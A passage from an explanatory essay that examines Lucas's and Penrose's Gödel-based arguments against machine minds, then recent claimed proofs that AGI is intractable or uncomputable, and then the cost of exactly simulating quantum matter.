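Let PA(ω) be the system that contains every axiom in the series. (Mathematicians use ω, omega, for the first number after all the finite ones.) A computer can list these axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies again, and PA(ω) cannot prove Con(PA(ω)). Lucas argues that the mind surpasses the program at this point, because a human who looks at the program from outside can add Con(PA(ω)) and continue. But adding Con(PA(ω)) is also a rule, which a longer program can include. That program will continue past ω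 until it reaches another stage that its rules do not cover.

To go further, a human or a machine needs a way to name the later stages, and Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can name them all. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter inferred that humans would eventually run out of names too. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on the debate, Lucas (2003) answers that this assumes what Hofstadter needs to prove, that minds have the limits of machines. He adds that the human only has to go one step beyond the latest machine. That is true, but a machine can also take that step, by adding one more consistency statement, so neither side can stay ahead permanently.

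Feferman reports Turing's 1939 finding that if the step is repeated far enough, every true statement of the form "this program never halts" becomes provable at some stage, and surprisingly early. But a stage can have many names, and what becomes provable depends on the name. For a program *p*, the useful name might describe a series that continues normally for as long as *p* runs and loops back on itself if *p* halts. To know that this name is legitimate, a mathematician must already know that *p* never halts. Feferman agrees with Penrose that the process gives no mechanical way to find such truths, but it does not give humans a non-mechanical way either.

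Even if we know that a system is consistent, adding the statement that it is consistent as an axiom can make it inconsistent. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a new system that is consistent if PA is, because PA cannot refute that axiom. The statement that this new system is consistent is then true, but adding it produces a contradiction. It implies that PA, which is part of the system, is consistent, and the false axiom says the opposite. Feferman gives this example to correct Penrose, who had stated that a consistent system always remains consistent when its Gödel sentence becomes an axiom.

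### Does the human know that the machine is consistent?

Lucas's critics disagree about which step of his argument is wrong, which Lucas took as a sign that he was not entirely wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to step 4, the claim that a human can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the human must also know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, but a system that matched a whole human mind would be vastly more complicated.

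Lucas replies that the human can ask whoever proposes the machine as a model of the mind whether it is consistent, and that this person should be able to answer. An inconsistent machine will prove any statement, which no sane person would do. If the machine is consistent, the human has the missing premise and can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true.

This makes the contest unfair because only the human has outside help. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) points out that a formal system could also learn from an outside source that it is consistent, and conclude without contradiction that its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas would say that this information makes it a different machine, but if the human mind is a machine, the information changes the human in the same way.

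A person can think that the mind is a machine without being able to say which machine it is. Lucas considers the claim empty without that detail, since a black box might contain anything. But physiologists had good reason to think that digestion was chemical long before they could list the reactions.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley put Lucas in the machine's position with a sentence along these lines: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. It doesn't follow that other people have a power of reasoning that Lucas lacks.

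### Mistakes and corrections

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines, which would not meet the consistency requirement in step 2. Lucas answers that human contradictions are more like a machine's occasional malfunctions than its normal operation, and that people try to get rid of them. He admits that whole communities can be wrong, as when naive set theory, which seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. He says the same could happen to arithmetic, but mathematicians would then try to repair it.

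Lucas also claims that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. That isn't true of all such machines. A computer could go through all programs one by one, claim that each will run forever, and run them side by side, withdrawing its claim about any program that halts. It would make infinitely many mistakes but eventually correct each one, so the claims it never withdrew would be exactly the true ones. No formal system can prove exactly those truths. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to the surviving claims because no computer, including this one, can list them. This computer would understand nothing, and an observer could not in general tell which of its current claims would last, but it shows that a self-correcting machine can be an ordinary computer and still escape the theorem.

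Penrose (1996), replying to nine reviewers of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, sets mistakes aside because mathematicians can in principle correct them. He is concerned with what ideal mathematical understanding could reach, and he asks how people could strive towards a non-computational ideal if they were computational. The self-correcting computer does approach such an ideal, though blindly. Penrose also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. But his critics need only doubt that anyone can be certain that every method mathematicians could ever use is sound.

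### Penrose and knowably sound algorithms

Penrose first defended his version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and set it out in terms of Turing machines in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that A is an algorithm for recognising programs that run for ever. A is sound, meaning that its verdict "runs for ever" is always correct, but it may give no verdict. As in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, a programmer can use A to write a program, K, that halts on its own text if A gives the verdict that this run will go on for ever, and otherwise never halts.

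If A is sound, it cannot give that verdict on K, because the verdict would be wrong. K therefore runs forever. Anyone who knows that A is sound can work this out, and so knows something that A can never establish.

Penrose concludes that human mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find mathematical truth. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, and Penrose remarks that none of the reviewers disputed it. But the conclusion still allows that mathematicians' brains follow a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound. Gödel thought he could not rule this out, and that people might even discover the algorithm by observation.

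Penrose finds the idea far-fetched. In the 1989 book he argued that mathematicians accept a proof only when they can reduce each step to something simple and obvious, so they cannot be relying on obscure rules that nobody could check. He also argues that the algorithm would have to correctly answer questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions did not affect our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding.

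Chalmers objects that an algorithm in the brain need not look like a set of axioms and rules. It might be more like a simulation of the whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can always find an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but its rules may be about as complicated as the original program, so nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. The steps of a written proof can be simple and obvious even if the brain process that finds and checks them is not. The argument from evolution has a similar weakness. A general ability to learn and reason could have made set theory possible as a by-product, and it is still disputed whether that ability is computational.

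Feferman found a series of technical errors in *Shadows*. The most important concerned ω-consistency, a stronger property than consistency. Penrose had wrongly assumed that the statement "this system is ω-consistent" was of the form "this program never halts". He conceded the error and used ordinary consistency in later printings. Feferman did not think the errors alone undermined Penrose's case. He too found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Gödel's theorem did nothing to strengthen this view. His own reason for it was that mathematicians arrive at proofs through insight and inspiration, not by searching mechanically through all possible proofs. AI systems that learn from examples don't search through all possible proofs either.

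### The new argument in *Shadows of the Mind*

*Shadows* also contains a different argument, which does not require anyone to examine a system and recognise that it is sound. Chalmers considered it much more challenging than the earlier ones. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all the methods of proof available to me.
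2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system gives a sound system, so F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove whatever I can derive from that supposition.
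6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same is true of any other formal system.

Chalmers thinks the mistake is step 2, the mathematician's certainty that her own methods are sound. He derives a contradiction from that certainty without assuming that she is a formal system. Using Gödel's technique, he constructs a sentence S that is true if and only if she does not believe it. She reasons that if she believed S, she would also believe that she believed it. But S implies that she doesn't believe it, so her beliefs would be contradictory. Since she is certain that they are not, she concludes that she does not believe S. That conclusion is equivalent to S, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are contradictory.

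Chalmers credits the idea to another of the reviewers, Daryl McCullough. Sarma (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, quotes McCullough's conclusion that people cannot formalise their reasoning and be absolutely certain that the result is sound. McCullough considers this a limit on reasoning about one's own reasoning, which does not put computers at a disadvantage to humans.

Penrose replies that the paradox arises only if the thinker's beliefs can be about anything. His argument needs only statements that a given program never halts. A being that asserted every true statement of this kind, and nothing else, could privately be certain that all its assertions were true without contradiction, because S is about beliefs and so is not a statement of this kind.

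This shows that certainty about one's own soundness can be harmless for a being that already goes beyond computation, but not that humans are entitled to such certainty. The restriction also doesn't help a computer program, because saying that a program will never contradict itself is equivalent to saying that a search for a contradiction will never halt, and a sound program cannot prove this about itself. If mathematicians are programs, their confidence in their own methods falls short of proof, and a mathematician who learned that she was F would have good reason to check F before relying on its soundness.

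The philosopher Peter Koellner analysed these arguments formally in two papers published in 2018. He drew on results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, which show that, under standard assumptions, an ideal knower cannot know of any particular machine that it produces exactly what the knower can know. But the knower can consistently know that *some* machine does, without knowing which. Lucas and Penrose need to rule out this possibility, but the standard assumptions allow it. Koellner found that the new argument in *Shadows* depends on notions of truth and provability that can apply to themselves, which can lead to paradoxes like the liar paradox. The argument fails in the formal system he used to avoid such paradoxes.

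### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems. In a 1951 lecture quoted by Feferman, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. Suppose that all the methods of mathematical proof that humans could ever use are sound, and that some machine could prove exactly the same theorems. The machine's Gödel sentence would then be true, but no human could ever prove it. This sentence is equivalent to the statement that a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, so humans could never determine whether the equation has one.

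According to Lucas, Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, because people keep finding new definitions of infinite numbers and stronger axioms for set theory. His theorem does not establish this, and it is hard to rule out the alternative, that some problems are absolutely unsolvable for humans. No one can prove that humans could never solve a particular problem, at least when the problem is whether a certain program halts. If the program did halt, running it for long enough would show this, so a proof that humans could never settle the question would show that the program runs for ever, which would settle it. The lack of confirmed examples is therefore no evidence that absolutely unsolvable problems do not exist.

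### What the argument still needs

The argument succeeds only if there is reason to believe that humans can recognise the consistency of any machine that might match them, without help that the machine does not also receive. Lucas relies on people having "got the hang" of Gödel's method, and admits that he cannot prove to a determined opponent that they can always continue applying it. Mathematicians trust a system because they understand its axioms, because nobody has found a contradiction in it, or because they can derive its consistency from that of a system they trust more. As far as anyone knows, none of this requires more than computation. A non-computational human ability would also require non-computational physics in the brain, which Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have tried to find.

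Some authors still appeal to the argument. Faizal and colleagues adopted it in 2025. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, lists it among the ideas behind a case that neural networks cannot lead to AGI, but also argues against it in an appendix.

Even a successful argument would not rule out a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Lucas calls the question that the machine cannot answer "niggling", and accepts that machines may outdo minds in nearly every other respect. Feferman observes that most everyday mathematics, and apparently all the mathematics used in science, fits into relatively weak formal systems, so a machine could do it without having to prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes more broadly that human understanding in general is not computational, but that conclusion requires a further argument connecting Gödel sentences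 with the understanding people use to cook a meal or diagnose an illness.

Lucas left room for humans to build an artificial mind. Turing had suggested that machines might change in kind above some critical level of complexity, as a nuclear pile does above a critical size. Lucas allowed that people might one day build something out of valves and relays that answered its own Gödel question correctly, but he would have said they had created a mind rather than a machine.

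## Proofs that artificial general intelligence is uncomputable or intractable

Lucas and Penrose argued that the human mind is not a machine. Several recent papers attempt proofs about AGI itself. They define AGI, or the task of building it, mathematically, and then try to show that the task would take an unrealistic amount of computation or that no algorithm could meet the definition.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

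*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), contains the most ambitious proof about how much computation it takes to build AGI. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program behaves as humans do. But they claim that nobody could find such a program in a realistic time by training on examples of human behaviour.

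They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour that a human might display in it. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to use the examples to find a program of at most *K* bits that behaves roughly like a human.

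The standard for "roughly" is very low. If there are |*B*| possible behaviours and a human might display |*Bₛ*| of them in situation *s*, a random choice is human-like with probability |*Bₛ*|/|*B*|. Ingenia's program *A* only has to do slightly better:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is human-like] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. If *n* is 1,000 and *d* is 2, a margin of one in a million is enough. The learning method can also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

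To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues prove that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a source produces pairs, each consisting of a string *x* of *n* bits and a single bit *y*. The solver receives a number *k* and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most *k* bits always works out *y* correctly from *x*.
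- **Chance:** no program of at most *k* bits is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*ᶜ), where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If *n* is 1,000 and *c* is 1/2, the limit in the second case is about 50.00000003%, practically the same as tossing a coin. The solver has to determine which case holds. This is hard even though the two cases are far apart, because data that follow an unknown rule can look just like coin tosses, and the number of programs that might contain the rule doubles with each extra bit of length. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for satisfiability, the problem about logical formulas described earlier, and for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

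Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, someone could treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour, set *K* equal to *k*, and give the pairs to the method. They would test the program it returned on fresh pairs, repeat the process many times, and look at the best score. In the perfect case, the method would very probably have found a program that does noticeably better than a coin. In the chance case, no program within the length limit *K* can do so. The best score would therefore show which case holds, and every step would be fast. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems such as this one have no fast solution, so they would conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

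They conclude from it that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one general human ability such as language or perception, though AGI remains possible in principle. They call such systems "decoys", which would be wrong in exponentially many situations however much they improved, and which rigorous tests would expose. They argue that building the abilities one at a time would not help, because a fast way of making and combining them would also be a fast way of making the whole mind.

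They also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to reconcile with systems that give acceptable answers to many everyday questions, since a random string of characters almost never does. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success on short questions doesn't refute it. But the theorem doesn't identify any level of complexity at which systems must start to fail.

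### Human data and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is about the wrong data. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task with examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a program can imitate quickly, and the appendix requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". A method that learned well from human data might fail on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, and its failure would then not show which case holds.

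The proof supports the conclusion that no fast method can learn from every such source, which researchers have known in outline since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is a source that no fast method can learn from.

Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the mathematics refers to humans. If human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and test image recognition, the same proof would imply that learning those labels is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to classify ImageNet photographs successfully in 2012. The proof would also imply that an even simpler task is intractable, namely learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

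Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish general human abilities, which apply to an unlimited range of situations, from tasks like chess that have a fixed set of possibilities. They might therefore answer that ImageNet is a narrow task, but the proof doesn't use this distinction, and the brightness rule works for pictures of any size.

Guerzhoy discusses another defence, which he finds in the paper and in a social media post by van Rooij, that the data are not completely arbitrary because a program must be able to generate them quickly. He replies that this requirement excludes very little. A program can quickly generate strings that break every rule of grammar, or scramble its input with a cryptographic hash function, whose output nobody knows how to reverse. Human behaviour is much more regular; chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

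Van Rooij and colleagues' result had a narrower scope in a talk that Neerlandistiek (2024) reported several months before Guerzhoy's paper. Learning a model of human cognition from examples was NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers of learning systems do make such assumptions, because learning requires them. Suppose a learner has seen the correct label, 0 or 1, for seven of the eight possible three-bit strings. Two rules fit those labels, one giving the last string a 0 and the other a 1. Unless the learner favours some rules over others, it can only guess.

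Researchers call this kind of preference an inductive bias. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so it did not have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each corner. This bias suits photographs but would be useless for hash functions. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, but nobody has proved that they never will.

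If some program matches a single source of data, there is a fast learning method for that source, which ignores the examples and prints the program. This doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know the program, but it means that worst-case intractability always concerns a whole class of sources. A theorem about human behaviour alone, which is a single source, would need a different kind of argument.

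The proof also depends on the limit on program length. In the chance case, no program of up to *k* bits does noticeably better than a coin flip, but a longer one might. If Ingenia's method could return longer programs, a good score would no longer show that the perfect case holds, and the reduction would fail. If Ingenia buys more memory, the theorem applies to the new limit, but with a new set of hard sources. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that extra memory would help with the same human data.

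### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the argument to claiming that a particular logical formula is hard to solve because satisfiability is hard in general. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that its solutions are quick to check. This remains true if every formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*", all of which have to be true together. With only two terms in each clause, however, the problem is easy. Consider this formula:

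- *p* or *q*
- not *p* or *r*
- not *p* or not *r*

If *p* is true, the second clause requires *r* to be true and the third requires it to be false. So *p* must be false. The first clause then requires *q* to be true, and these values satisfy the formula.

The same procedure works for every formula of this kind. A computer gives one variable a value and follows the consequences. If they contradict each other, it tries the other value, and if that fails too, the formula has no solution. If there is no contradiction, it can keep all the values it has set, because every clause they affect is already true. A formula with 1,000 variables needs at most 2,000 of these attempts, although it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments. The procedure fails for clauses with three terms. If *p* is false, "*p* or *q* or *r*" still allows either *q* or *r* to be true, so the computer has to make another choice, and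 the number of combinations it may have to try multiplies with each one.

Human behaviour might resemble the easy formulas or the hard ones. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that learning human behaviour is intractable, and does not claim to have shown that it is tractable. Engineers often manage problems that are intractable in the worst case, such as chip verification and protein folding.

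### Definitions that no algorithm can meet

If AGI were uncomputable, no computer could run it, even with unlimited time and memory. In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that "unlocks new and previously unknown functional capabilities". Their theorem is that no algorithm can demonstrate a functional capability that was not already present in it at the start. They argue that an AI can only use, combine and rearrange existing capabilities, so it can never be truly creative in science, engineering, art or sport.

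Whether this is true depends on what "already present" means. In one sense, everything a program will do is present from the start, because its code and inputs determine it. The program can still find something previously unknown, just as mathematicians had to discover the theorems that follow from Euclid's axioms. In a more ordinary sense, a capability is present only if the system can already use it. In that sense the theorem is false, because a program that starts with random chess moves and learns to beat its programmers has gained a capability.

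The restriction to combinations is also weaker than it sounds, because every program combines a few simple operations, such as copying a bit or comparing two numbers. A machine that can combine these operations freely could in principle gain any computable capability.

People meet the definition in the ordinary sense, since they invented aeroplanes and antibiotics. To meet it in the stricter sense, an inventor would have to produce something that did not result from any combination of their brain, education, surroundings and luck. A theorem about algorithms can't show that people do this.

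Mappouras has also proposed an empirical test, the "Turing Test 2.0", of whether an AI can extract new, applicable knowledge from raw data. He discusses it in *Irreducible Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. If the theorem concerns this ability, a machine that passed the test would be a counterexample.

#### The infinite choice barrier

Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier" uses a more demanding definition. In *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, an AGI has to reason across arbitrary contexts and adapt to unfamiliar environments without human guidance. Let *X* be a space of problems, Φ(*x*) the best answer to problem *x*, and π an algorithm that always gives an answer. The theorem states that for every ε > 0 there is some problem *x* for which

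Loss(π(*x*), Φ(*x*)) ≥ ε,

where the loss measures how far the algorithm's answer is from the best one. In other words, every algorithm does badly on at least one problem. The theorem assumes that *X* is infinite, that no program can list its members, and that the loss is "semantically non-trivial".

These assumptions are not enough to prove the theorem. For example, if *X* is the set of all programs that run for ever, no program can list *X*, but a word processor can correctly count the characters in the text of any program in it. The theorem also needs the assumption that no algorithm can compute the best answers. With that assumption, it adds little to Turing's result about the halting problem, and it applies equally to people who follow a fixed method.

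The proof sketch starts from the claim that being within ε of the best answer on every problem is a non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. Rice's theorem doesn't imply that no program has the property. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it always adds two numbers correctly, but it is easy to write a program that does.

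Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, identifies a dilemma in defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem. If the range of problems is broad enough, it includes halting questions, and no algorithm can solve them all. If the range is narrowed until an algorithm can succeed, the definition depends mainly on which problems were chosen. Majumdar adds that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality either. Their abilities suit the environments and cultures they grew up in, and they often fail at long calculations that are trivial for a machine. Proving that machines do not give the best answer to every problem therefore doesn't distinguish them from people.

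### Accuracy, trust and self-reference

One recent theorem does describe problems that people can solve and a given machine cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- It is trusted, meaning that some group of people assume that it is accurate.
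- It reasons at human level, meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a mirror image of the program *K* from Penrose's argument. Suppose that a system *A* always finishes and classifies programs by whether they always finish. The new program, *G*, runs *A* on *G*, then loops forever if *A* classifies *G* as always finishing, and otherwise stops. By the same reasoning as before, *G* stops if *A* is accurate. People who trust *A* can therefore conclude that *G* stops, but *A* cannot classify *G* correctly.

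Panigrahy and Sharan draw a narrower conclusion than Penrose did. They claim only that accurate and trusted systems fail to solve some problems, and they accept that human reasoning is error-prone.

Their result also has a version with a time limit, so it doesn't depend on programs that run for ever. For any number of steps *T*, they construct a program that does not finish within *T* steps, and anyone who trusts *A* can prove this in a few lines. The program runs *A* to predict whether the program will finish within *T* steps, and stops as soon as *A* outputs that it won't. If *A* gave that answer quickly, the program would finish in time and the answer would be false, so *A* cannot give it without running for almost *T* steps. If *T* is a trillion, a person can reach the answer in a few minutes, while *A* has to run for nearly a trillion steps or output "don't know". Similar theorems cover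 planning and finding routes through a network. Another covers systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers, even if those probabilities may be off by as much as 25 percentage points.

The human advantage comes from the definition of trust as an assumption, which may rest on a proof or on experience and may be mistaken. Without it, people can prove only that *if* *A* is accurate, then *G* finishes. A machine can prove this too, as Putnam pointed out against Lucas. People who trust *A* assume it is accurate and conclude that *G* finishes. *A* cannot act on the same assumption, because *G* does the opposite of whatever *A* answers. A second machine that trusted *A* could solve the problem as easily as a person.

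A human in *A*'s position would face the same difficulty. Suppose a mathematician, Maria, never makes a false claim about programs, and her colleagues trust her. A program prompts her to type whether it will finish. It loops forever if she types "yes", and stops if she types anything else or nothing for an hour. Maria would be wrong if she typed "yes", so she won't, and the program will stop. Her colleagues can say that it will stop, but she can't type that answer into the program.

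Maria could still whisper the answer to a colleague, since the program only receives what she types. Whispering wouldn't help if the program contained an exact simulation of her brain, as *G* contains the code of *A*. The program would act on any answer the simulated Maria gave, even a whispered one, and the real Maria would give the same answer in the same circumstances. She avoids this problem only if no program can reproduce her answers, which the theorem doesn't show.

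The definition of human-level reasoning is also stricter than the usual definitions of AGI. It requires a system to solve every problem that any human can provably solve, which no individual human can do. People also make mistakes, so they are not accurate in the theorem's sense. A machine that matched a well-educated adult, errors included, would not contradict the theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and say that a limited system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

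### Certifying general intelligence

Majumdar also proves a theorem about recognising AGI rather than building it. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Whether a program counts as AGI is then a semantic property, and by an argument like Rice's, no algorithm can certify every AGI program without also certifying some that are not AGI. The same limit applies to a system that examines itself, so Majumdar concludes that a plan for an AI to improve itself repeatedly is ill-posed if it relies on the AI certifying its own generality.

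None of this suggests that AGI cannot exist. The theorem holds only if some program is AGI, because Rice's argument applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If no program could be AGI, an algorithm could classify every program correctly by rejecting them all.

The theorem also doesn't prevent people from collecting good evidence short of proof. A tester who gives a system 10,000 tasks drawn at random from the agreed distribution can estimate its success rate to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Universities certify people in a similar way, by asking them a sample of the questions they should be able to answer.

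Majumdar also warns that a very small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI, because there may be "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which performance drops sharply. How much this matters depends on how one measures the change. If 1% of the probability moves to different tasks, the average success rate falls by at most one percentage point, so only systems close to the pass mark could lose AGI status. If every task changes slightly, for example through rewording, performance may fall much further. People have similar weaknesses. For example, many fluent readers slow down badly when a page is upside down.

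### What a valid proof would have to specify

A proof that machines can't match humans would need a definition of AGI that humans satisfy. The definition would have to specify the tasks, how often each one occurs, what counts as success, what resources a system may use, and a required success rate that people actually reach. It should measure success rather than imitation. Under AI-by-Learning, a program that plays chess better than any human could fail because it makes moves that humans wouldn't.

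The proof would also have to show that these particular tasks are hard, even for learning methods whose biases suit them. Guerzhoy considers the possibility that human behaviour contains functions that no fast method can learn. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps including cryptographic ones that are practically impossible to work out from their inputs and outputs alone. But people also write down the steps and the textbooks that explain them, and a machine could learn the method from these. If the output depends on a secret key, no machine or person without the key can predict it.

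Finally, the proof would have to be compatible with the existence of human intelligence. Evolution produced brains that can learn human behaviour from a few years of experience, so a proof that covers every possible method has to show why engineers could not find an equally good starting point for learning. It might show that the search would take too much computation, but that would require actual figures. NP-hardness concerns how the required computation grows in the worst case and doesn't determine how much a task of a particular size needs, so van Rooij and colleagues cannot conclude from it that AGI is out of reach for the next few decades.

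## The cost of simulating matter exactly

Even if physics is computable, as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle holds, simulating a piece of matter exactly might take more memory, time or energy than anyone could ever provide. Physicists can calculate these requirements, which they cannot do for learning human behaviour.

### Why quantum states take so much memory

The simplest quantum systems have two basic states, labeled 0 and 1. One example is the spin of an electron, which can point up or down. In a quantum computer, such a system is called a qubit. Two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, fully describe a qubit's state. The square of an amplitude's size gives the probability of finding the qubit in the corresponding state.

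Two qubits have four joint states (00, 01, 10 and 11), and in general each has its own amplitude. If the qubits were independent, the amplitude for 01 would be the first qubit's amplitude for 0 times the second's amplitude for 1, and two separate descriptions would be enough. But qubits that have interacted are usually entangled, which means no pair of separate descriptions gives the right joint amplitudes. Each additional qubit doubles the number of joint states, so describing *n* qubits generally takes 2ⁿ amplitudes.

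Computers usually store an amplitude in 16 bytes, so the 2³⁰ amplitudes of 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Fifty qubits take about 18 million gigabytes. A state of 300 qubits has 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a speck of dust contains far more than 300 particles.

*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50-qubit simulation on JUPITER, a machine that can perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second. JUPITER's memory was eight times too small, so the team compressed each amplitude to two bytes, losing some precision. An earlier version of the program had already simulated 48 qubits, according to *Benchmarking Supercomputers with the Jülich Universal Quantum Computer Simulator* (2019), so six years of progress in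 supercomputers added two qubits.

These figures are for a program that can handle any quantum state. Many states are much simpler, and programs called tensor networks take advantage of this. For a chain of particles, a tensor network stores a small table of numbers for each particle and links it to the tables of its neighbours. A chain of 100 qubits with 20,000 numbers in each table takes two million numbers instead of 10³⁰. The tables have to grow as the particles become more entangled, exponentially in the worst case.

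Designing a simulation for a specific purpose can reduce the computation even further. De Raedt and colleagues report that 65,531 is the largest number anyone has factored by simulating a general quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring. A program written only to simulate that algorithm factored 549,755,813,701.

### Feynman's quantum computer

Feynman (1982), in *Simulating Physics with Computers*, proposed that a simulation is acceptable only if the size of the computer grows in proportion to the region of space and time it simulates. A computer that stores every amplitude breaks this rule.

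A computer can simulate ordinary random events without storing the probability of every outcome. A table of probabilities for the joint outcomes of ten dice would need about 60 million entries, but a computer with a random-number generator can roll ten simulated dice instead, and over many rolls the outcomes will occur with the right frequencies. Feynman was content with this kind of imitation and asked whether a classical computer could imitate quantum systems in the same way. When he rewrote the quantum equations to look like equations for ordinary probabilities, some of the "probabilities" were negative, and he knew of no way to simulate an event with a probability of −0.1.

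He used pairs of photons to show that the difficulty is real. An atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and each passes through a crystal that sends it one of two ways. If the two crystals are at the same angle, the results always agree, and if they are at right angles, the results always differ. If each photon carried a fixed result for every angle, the results at 0° and 90° would have to differ, so the result would have to change in at least one of the three 30° steps between them. Results from crystals 30° apart could therefore agree at most two-thirds of the time on average. Quantum theory predicts three-quarters, and experiments confirm it.

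This rules out a classical computer whose separate parts imitate the separate photons without communicating, but not classical simulation in general. A laptop that keeps both photons in one memory can easily produce the right frequencies. However, every known classical method that works for all quantum systems takes exponential time. Most computer scientists think that no faster method exists, but nobody has proved it.

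Feynman proposed building the computer itself from quantum parts. Fifty qubits can be in a state that takes 2⁵⁰ numbers to describe without having to store those numbers. He conjectured that one kind of quantum machine could simulate every quantum system, at least if space and time are treated as discrete. He wasn't sure, though, that his design covered particles such as electrons.

In 1996 the physicist Seth Lloyd proved that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any system with local interactions, in which each part directly affects only a few others. In a chain of *n* qubits, for example, each might interact only with its neighbours. All the interactions happen at once, but the computer applies them one after another, each for a very short time, and then repeats the cycle. Applying them in sequence introduces a small error, because each interaction changes the state that the next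 one acts on. With *m* cycles, the total error after time *t* is at most proportional to *nt*²/*m*. To keep the error constant for a given *t*, the number of cycles must grow in proportion to *n*, and each cycle takes about *n* operations. Doubling the chain's length therefore takes about four times as many operations, whereas it squares the number of amplitudes a classical computer would have to store. Later researchers extended these methods to electrons and came close to meeting Feynman's rule.

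Lloyd's proof is about how a system changes from a starting state the computer can prepare, but finding a system's lowest-energy state can be hard even for a quantum computer. Physical systems don't always reach that state either. Window glass, for example, has never settled into the lower-energy arrangement of a crystal.

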